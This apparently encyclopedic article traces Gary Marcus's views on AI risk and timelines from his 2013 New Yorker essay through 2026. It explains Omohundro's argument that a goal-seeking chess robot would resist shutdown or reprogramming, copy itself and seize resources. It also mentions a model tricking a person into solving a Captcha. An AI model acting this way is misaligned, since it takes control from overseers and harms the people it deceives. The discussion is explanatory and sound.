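# Gary Marcus's 2013 New Yorker essay on the threat of artificial intelligence

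## 2013: the book, the essay and its forecast

In October 2013 the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in *The New Yorker* on the danger artificial intelligence (AI) might one day pose. The essay reviewed *Our Final Invention*, a new book by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, which warns that machines far more capable than any person could drive humanity to extinction. Marcus took the warning seriously but expected such machines much later than enthusiasts did. The account below draws on other people's reports of the essay and on Marcus's other writings, not on the essay itself.

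Marcus came to the subject from psychology. He was a professor at New York University. According to PBS's *In conversation with Gary Marcus on robots and Spike Jonze's Her*, he directed the Center for Language and Music there and studied what babies and toddlers know about language and music. He also blogged about AI for *The New Yorker*, often to complain of exaggeration. *James Barrat and Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a report by the technology blog 33rd Square on a joint television appearance, quotes his view that overhyped stories about new technology often end in "long-term disappointment". His main technical complaint was that computers lacked common sense.

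### From self-improvement to a fight over resources

Barrat's case combines two older ideas. The one about speed comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, the new machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

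Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that most writers leave out this condition. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. According to Barrat, he later changed his mind and came to see superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything) as the greatest threat.

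Barrat's opening chapter is a story about an AI, the Busy Child, that rewrites its own program every few minutes and gains 3 percent in intelligence each time. It passes the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most or all mental tasks, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The arithmetic works, since 234 gains of 3 percent multiply intelligence by about 1,000, and one rewrite every twelve minutes would fit that many into two days. But the result depends on the gain staying at 3 percent, which the story assumes. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the total improvement would level off at about 6 percent.

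Speed alone would not make the machine dangerous, so Barrat draws on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro to explain what would. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Omohundro argued that some aims, such as self-preservation and gaining resources, would serve almost any goal, so a capable enough machine would pursue them whatever its makers built it to do. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

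*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a chess-playing robot should try to stay on simply because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this logic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off. An action that lowers the chance of shutdown by one percentage point then adds ten expected wins. If the robot's planning counts only wins, it will choose that action whenever doing so loses fewer than ten wins elsewhere, regardless of what its owner wants. Reprogramming the robot to play draughts would be as bad as shutdown by this measure, since it would win no more chess games.

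The same reasoning applies to resources. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website, Omohundro points out that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so acquiring more of both becomes a subgoal. Copies of itself in scattered places would protect it against the loss of any one. Years earlier, in a conference talk he posted as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he had concluded that unless its designers take great care, a chess robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources.

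A machine could do all this without malice. The matter and energy that people live on could also be used to build computers, and a goal defined only in terms of chess gives people no weight. Barrat compares people to field mice, whose dens farmers plough under without hating them. In his own scenario, microscopic self-copying factories turn the planet's material into whatever the machine can use, and the waste heat burns up the biosphere.

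*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that the chess example makes no sense. A chess program searches only among moves and positions, and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so no amount of computing power could lead it to a plan for stealing computers. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but it has much less force against the kind of machine Barrat has in mind, which searches among actions in the world, as an AGI would have to. Even for that kind of machine, Barrat's argument describes only what happens by default. He writes that a goal-seeking system will go to ridiculous lengths "without meticulous, countervailing instructions", which leaves open how hard such instructions are to write.

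### What Marcus accepted

Marcus repeated the core of this argument in his essay, including Omohundro's remark that a smart enough chess robot might also want to build a spaceship. 33rd Square's *Artificial Intellligence* (2013), published the same month as the essay, reports his argument that nobody can simply dismiss the risk of machines outwitting people in battles for resources. Macmillan's page for *Our Final Invention* advertises the book with a milder line from Marcus, who says Barrat makes a strong case that people should be "at least a little worried".

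*Terminated* (2014), a report from the news site WND, quotes him as expecting that computers will eventually be able to program themselves, which Good's intelligence explosion requires. He added that if machines are going to overtake people, "the real question is about values": how to instil them, and how to negotiate with machines whose values differ greatly from ours.

It is less clear how far Marcus doubted that every goal-seeking system has the drives Omohundro described. 33rd Square says only that such drives "may be inherent" in goal-driven systems above a certain intelligence, and reports no objection from Marcus. His closest recorded objection came when he appeared with Barrat on *CBS This Morning*. *Terminated* reports that he said machines might fight people for resources but that this was "not guaranteed", and immediately added that nobody had a guarantee against it either. He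 therefore doubted that the conflict was inevitable, which is a much weaker claim than that Omohundro's reasoning fails. He described a simpler problem as already present, that of machines doing what people tell them to do when people wanted something else.

Earlier in the year, Marcus had explained why a danger could be both distant and urgent. Edge, the website of the literary agent John Brockman, had asked some 150 contributors what people should be worried about, and Marcus presented the collection to *New Yorker* readers on 15 January in *What We Should Fear?* (2013). In his own answer, *Unknown Unknowns* (Marcus, 2013), he wrote that people neglect unclear and distant risks for four psychological reasons. Vivid information moves them more than abstract information does. They discount the future, taking a dollar now over two dollars in a year. They dwell on the problem immediately in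 front of them, and they tend to believe in a just world where nature rights itself.

His example was climate change. The geochemist Wallace Broecker published a warning about global warming in 1975, and for decades people ignored it, many of them assuming that nature would sort itself out. Marcus thought that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were in a similar position. He expected that all three would probably do more good than harm in the long run, but he saw serious arguments that any of them could end the species, and thought nobody knew enough to calculate the risk. The United States was spending more than $2.5 billion a year on studying climate change. By his "informal reckoning", spending on research into the risks of the other three came to less than 1 percent of that, or under $25 million. His argument did not depend on when AGI would arrive, so he could dismiss predictions that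 it would come soon and still ask for more work on the danger.

### At least double Kurzweil's wait

Both 33rd Square and *Terminated* quote Marcus's forecast that by 2100 machines would probably have overtaken people "not just at chess or trivia questions" but in nearly every field, including science and medicine. For human-level AI, he compared his forecast with that of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts it for 2029. Marcus (2024) reports in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil defines it as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can.

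In the passage that 33rd Square quotes, Marcus says that Kurzweil expects human-level AI in less than two decades and that "my estimate is at least double that". Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 16 years away in 2013, so doubling the wait puts Marcus's forecast at 2045 at the earliest. If "less than two decades" is read as a full twenty years, the earliest date becomes 2053. Marcus set no latest date for human-level AI, but he thought machines would probably be smarter than people by the end of the century, which serves as a rough limit.

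His reasons were that researchers had made little progress on common sense and that the software problems were much harder than Kurzweil let on. On CBS he gave the example of whether alligators can go over hurdles in a steeplechase, a question that any person can answer but a computer of the time might not. In an undated interview excerpted on the blog Afflictor, he flatly rejected Kurzweil's date ("that's not going to happen") and wondered whether the wait would be decades or centuries. He never doubted that the machines would come, and wrote in the essay that "the only real difference between enthusiasts and skeptics is a time frame". He kept to the longer time frame the next year in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (Marcus, 2014).

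Although Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic, his forecast was close to the expert opinion of the day. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent about 550 people a questionnaire, which they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability that such a machine would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. The medians were as follows.

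| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on the AGI conferences, whose participants were committed to the project and made up 42 percent of the replies. According to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the most-cited authors were the only group in any survey of the period that consisted mainly of AI scientists, was not mostly enthusiasts and was chosen by an objective criterion. Their median was 2050, which is consistent with Marcus's "2045 at the earliest". The comparison is loose, because his figure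 is a lower limit while theirs is the date by which they saw an even chance, and because doing most jobs is a different test from doing any cognitive task.

Only 29 of those authors replied, and people who thought the question silly may have ignored it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply and got three more responses. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but were far too few to settle whether they did.

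Their paper also bears on Marcus's remark, quoted in *Terminated*, that "virtually everyone in the A.I. field" believes machines will eventually overtake people. Only 4 percent of their respondents said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach one half. But they also reprint a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 41 percent of 123 answers were that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The Dartmouth wording is stricter, which may explain much of the gap, but "virtually everyone" was still too strong.

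Barrat had run his own poll with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, by email after the AGI-11 conference. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 people answered, out of more than 200 registrations. They chose the period in which they believed AGI, "however I define it", would arrive. Nearly half said before 2030, and nearly 90 percent said before 2100. The choices were broad bands, so the poll gives no exact median year, but the median must lie beyond 2030, most likely in the band from 2030 to 2049. The respondents were AGI enthusiasts, and many chose periods near Kurzweil's date. About 85 percent also thought AGI would be good for humankind, so Barrat wrote his book knowing that most of the people he had polled disagreed with its message.

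### Two other reviewers

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, identified as the reviewer by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013), praised the book in Scientific American's review, *Our Final Invention*. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, which features heavily in it. He was less sure than Barrat that trouble was coming, and he conceded that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. But he argued that the stakes were high enough for even a small chance to deserve serious attention. He considered a major AI event much more probable than a major asteroid impact, which NASA was already working on. He faulted Barrat for giving only about half a chapter to what anyone could do.

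The blogger Peter (2014), in a post also titled *Our Final Invention*, was much harder on Barrat's book. He read it as a less rigorous version of the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. (Marcus reviewed a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in 2025.) He complained that Barrat shows too little curiosity about why so many experts disagree. Peter also thought it an open question whether a machine clever enough to take over the world would still read its chess goal in the narrowest way or would work out what its makers had meant, and he thought Barrat did little to rule out the second possibility.

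The weakest claim, in Peter's view, was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI thought this too improbable to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. If it took years, people would have time to notice problems and respond, and the first AGI would be less likely to take over the world. Müller and Bostrom had also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, once high-level machine intelligence existed. The most-cited authors gave a median probability of 5 percent within two years and 50 percent within thirty. The AGI conference-goers gave medians of 15 and 90 percent. Enthusiasts and sceptics disagreed about both when human-level AI would come and what would happen afterward, and Marcus's remark about a time frame leaves out the second disagreement.

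## 2014 to 2024: from a distant danger to dated bets

In the decade after the essay, Marcus still believed that machines would eventually match people and that nobody knew how to control them. But he changed his predicted dates and his view of which danger deserved attention first.

### Still decades away

In PBS's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 interview about the film *Her*, Marcus said that machines able to do almost anything as well as people "might take 50 or 100 years". That would mean between 2064 and 2114, though his essay had allowed for 2045. He thought it would take 30 to 50 years to build a machine that could talk about anything, like Samantha, the film's AI, and about 50 to give it her insight into people. These look like rough estimates that he probably did not check against the essay. He was as undecided about the danger as before. He had some reason to think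 that stories of runaway machines were fanciful, but no proof, so he wanted people to start investing in safety "sooner rather than later".

By the end of that year the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had both warned that AI might threaten humanity. In his December article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Marcus granted that they had a point but put the threat many decades off. He was more worried that people were already handing power to automated systems, such as stock-trading software and self-driving cars, without knowing whether those systems could cope. He proposed laws on risky uses of automation and more money for program verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its designers intended. Nelson reports in *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) that Marcus complained there was "absolutely no way, so far, of predicting or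 regulating what comes next". Marcus also pointed out that a computer could do damage without being superintelligent, for instance by setting off a stock-market crash, and nine years later this became his main argument.

Marcus argued that superintelligence was far away because no computer could learn a new video game as a teenager can. Nelson objected that the AI company DeepMind had already shown a program that taught itself the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Enduro by trial and error. Marcus discussed the Atari program in a 2016 interview, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*. An Atari joystick has nine positions and one button, so the program chooses among only 18 moves at any moment, and it can replay the game endlessly at almost no cost. A household robot has countless options, and some mistakes, such as putting the cat in the dishwasher, are unacceptable even once.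 This is a good answer, because teenagers pick up a game quickly and the program needed an enormous number of attempts.

His view of how progress would come has held up less well. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (Marcus, 2015), he saw no limit in principle ("carbon isn't magical") and considered three ways AI might succeed: faster computers, better learning algorithms with more data, or an understanding of what evolution built into the human brain. He bet on the third. His examples of what machines could not yet do were writing an essay that would pass a freshman composition class and passing an eighth-grade science exam. By 2023 large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, could do both. Their makers had relied on faster computers, more data and better learning algorithms.

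### Rebooting AI

In 2019 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *Rebooting AI*, a book on how to build AI that people can trust. Town Hall Seattle (2019), which hosted a talk by Marcus that October, summarizes the book's thesis as a call to put common sense and deep understanding ahead of statistics and data collection. Marcus explained the idea to Violante the same month, in *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*. He said that early AI researchers had written everything into their programs by hand, while their successors were trying to have machines learn almost everything from scratch. Biology does something in between, he said, since genes supply a rough draft that experience revises, and he wanted AI researchers to do the same. He thought it would be a huge advance if machines understood space, time and causality as well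 as a five-year-old does. He also warned of a "gullibility gap", the habit of crediting a machine with intelligence after a few minutes of good behaviour.

Marcus moved furthest from his 2013 position in this interview. When Violante asked which risk kept him up at night, he named people's emphasis on "unlikely scenarios (like robots taking over the world)" when they should be making AI reliable enough for driverless cars and eldercare. Six years earlier he had complained that hardly anyone funded research into such scenarios. The two complaints are compatible if public worry had grown much faster than useful research, but "unlikely" is still much more dismissive than the "not guaranteed" of 2013. He was still interested in giving machines values. He told Violante that a machine could not weigh the risks of its actions until it understood what "harm" is, and that current systems had no way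 to do that.

### Five tests for Elon Musk

In May 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* and offered to bet $100,000 against it. His main argument was that current techniques had plenty of data on everyday situations but very little on unusual ones, so they looked better than they were. For example, a few weeks earlier, a Tesla that its owner had "summoned" had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Marcus thought that AGI needed several new techniques, and that seven years might well be too short to invent them and get them out of the laboratory.

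He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. That is too loose to settle a bet, so he adapted five tests from work with Davis. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what their conflicts and motivations are
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts and motivations that go beyond the literal text
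3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert, without merely gluing together existing libraries
5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can check, as it can with proofs in the programming language Lean.

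Musk would win if AI passed at least three, and Marcus would win otherwise. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general".

The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and within days other supporters had raised the pool to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside an earlier one between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Musk never replied, so only Marcus's public forecast remains. It commits him to much less than the essay did, because he could be right about 2029 and wrong about 2045.

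### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. The following March, Marcus and Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Some people wondered whether Marcus had changed his mind about how close AGI was. Marcus wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he had not. He still considered large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he did not think that machines would rapidly improve themselves any time soon.

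Marcus worried about "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI, by which he meant unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that can act in the outside world. He argued that power often matters more than intelligence, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Companies were now giving language models access to the outside world. The startup Adept had just raised $350 million to let them operate almost any software, and OpenAI had observed a model tricking a person into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. Marcus expected criminals to use such models for fraud and propaganda. At worst, he thought, terrorists might use them to help start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19. Much of this was conjecture, and the Europol report he relied on was also about what criminals might do. He said only that the odds were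 above zero.

In 2013 Marcus had argued that people should start working early on a distant danger, but he now argued that part of the danger would arrive before AGI. He also dropped his 2019 complaint, writing that it helped nobody to criticise people for worrying about the wrong risks. He wanted today's models to serve as a "dress rehearsal" for machines that might be harder to control.

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had often quarrelled with Marcus, left Google that spring and spoke publicly about the risks of AI. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, Marcus wrote that they still differed on technical details but now agreed that the risks were serious in both the short and the long term. On 16 May, Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He asked for a safety review, like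 the one for new drugs, before companies release AI widely.

In an interview that the Taipei Times (2023) published in June, Marcus said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough. His general worry was that companies were building systems they could not control well. In October he responded to a television interview with Hinton by inserting his own replies into the transcript, a format that Downes copied in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* In his replies, Marcus wrote that he was "much more worried about bad actors deliberately misusing AI", whereas the argument he had taken over from Barrat and Omohundro did not require a bad actor.

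### Ten tasks for Miles Brundage

In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that too, and in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* he reports that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Later that year he found someone willing to take a bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had left OpenAI in October after six years there and expected rapid progress. On 30 December Marcus and Brundage published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

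If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They say that ordinary adults might be expected to do four of the tasks, that two need expert ability, and that four push the limits of the most proficient humans. The levels below are based on the assumption that they listed the tasks in that order.

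| Task | Level | In the Musk offer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters, their conflicts and motivations, and how these changed | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| 2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Yes |
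| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult | No |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world | Ordinary adult | No |
| 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | No |
| 6. Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines, on the same conditions as in the Musk offer | Expert | Yes |
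| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Top human | No |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Top human | No |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Top human | No |
| 10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Top human | Yes |

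A panel that both men accept will judge whether each task could be done at modest cost, even if nobody has done it. The suggested budget is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, the two men narrowed it to 20 papers that rely mostly on mathematics already in computer-checkable libraries, and the AI must convert all 20.

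At 10 to 1, Brundage would need to be more than 91 percent sure of winning for the bet to favour him. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. They warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

Marcus's bet with Brundage is much safer for him than his offer to Musk. An AI could meet the Musk terms by understanding films and novels and converting proofs, without cooking a meal or writing a good book. Brundage needs eight successes, so those three would leave him five short. The six ordinary and expert tasks plus the proofs make only seven, so he cannot win unless AI also produces a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage also has two years less than Musk would have had. The absence of a cooking task helps him a little, because he doesn't have to depend on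 progress in robotics.

Early forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus show this gap. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters together gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. On a linked question, forecasters put the chance that AI would pass at least three of the five Musk tests before 2030 at 96 percent. So Marcus could well beat Brundage even if AI does most of what he told Musk it would not do by 2029. In December 2026 the Brundage deadline was still a year away.

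### How researchers' forecasts moved

While Marcus was making these offers, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues were asking AI researchers for dates too. In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The group repeated the survey in 2022, as AI Impacts describes in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and again in October 2023, when it wrote to authors from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results of the three surveys.

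| Survey | Replies | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

For the "all tasks" question, respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the years in which the average probability reached 10 and 50 percent.

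The 50 percent date for all tasks barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider sample does not seem to explain the shift, because the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. The new date of 2047 is close to the earliest date Marcus thought possible in 2013. Even so, respondents expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward.

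The dates in the last two columns of the table should be close together, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Yet in 2023 respondents put the date for jobs 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but suggest several possible reasons. Before answering about all occupations, people had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of the hardest cases. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Some people may also have answered the occupations question by guessing when employers would adopt the machines, although it was only about what would be feasible.

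A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. In 2023, respondents given the first wording put an even chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, while those given the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the researchers average them.

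These surveys are hard to compare with others because their definitions differ. Müller and Bostrom had asked only about most jobs, so the later date in the 2016 survey does not show that experts had become more cautious. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked about "every or almost every task" and got 2060. The 13-year shift is more reliable than any of the dates, because both figures behind it came from the same question.

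Respondents' estimates of what would follow changed much less. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than people within two years of matching them at every task. For the same change within thirty years, the median was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in the later surveys. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

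## 2025 and 2026: how far AI and the forecasts have moved

At the end of 2026, forecasts of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2027 to 2050. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they also define "AGI" differently.

### Where the forecasts stand

The latest expert survey on when AGI will arrive comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's members answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and that their median forecast was 2050.

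Metaculus asks about two levels of AI, "weakly general AI" and the harder "general AI". According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the criteria, general AI must pass a Turing test (a judge cannot tell it from a person), show robotic skills, and score highly on both MMLU (exam questions) and APPS (programming problems).

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives their newest forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

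| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| Metaculus | Between July and October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027; middle half of forecasts September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus | Between July and October 2026 | General AI | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
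| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI was mid-2030 when OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were the systems closest to passing. It was 2032 or 2033 for most of 2025 and back to 2031 by February 2026, according to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines*. It has since moved to November 2030, almost where it began. Their median date for weakly general AI is about nine months earlier than a previous reading of June 2028. They also expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding the two medians gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI.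 Different people answered each question, but the robotics requirement probably explains part of this discrepancy.

The *AI 2027* team's forecasts swung more widely, first later and then earlier. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* reports that the team's median for AGI had slipped from 2027 to 2030 by January 2026, because companies had deployed autonomous agents more slowly than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole team expected one in 2027.

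### The report that moved them

The largest single cause of that change was a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

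Both numbers are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Public data give some support for the acceleration itself. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The claim that AI is now causing most of the speed-up depends much more on the redacted evidence.

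If METR is right, researchers are getting far more than twice as much done. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, doubling total progress from two units to four requires three from better methods. Finding those methods takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output requires nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates that the increase in labour is between four and nine times. Allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find raises the estimate to about ten, and Anthropic's staff informally report twelve.

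Lifland and colleagues estimate the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that level by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and refitting their main model gives February 2027. These methods draw on much the same information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

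Forecasters' recent track records also count against LEAP's late date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had predicted much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the chance of an upheaval in 2027 seriously but thinks forecasters overreacted to METR. In *AI #194* (2026), he tells readers to also prepare for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

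Marcus's "number one" prediction at the GITEX technology summit in Dubai was that AGI will not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, published on 7 December 2026. The news agency defines AGI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at human level. Metaculus forecasters would probably agree, since they gave general AI less than a 25 percent chance of arriving before March 2028. The *AI 2027* team gives his prediction roughly even odds. The prediction covers only one year, so it could easily come true even if his 2013 forecast of 2045 or later turns out badly wrong.

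### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, the Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had expected AI to need 27 years for a problem of this kind, and it took less than three. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had learned little from it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already nearing a solution with AI tools. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew their approach. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

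Then, in November, with Claude's help, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep implications for how prime numbers are distributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people had misread it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months, and Marcus believed current AI could not have done it alone. The pair also relied on Lean and its library mathlib, more than two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, and medicine and business have no comparable resource. Marcus compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on brute force and did not generalise to much else.

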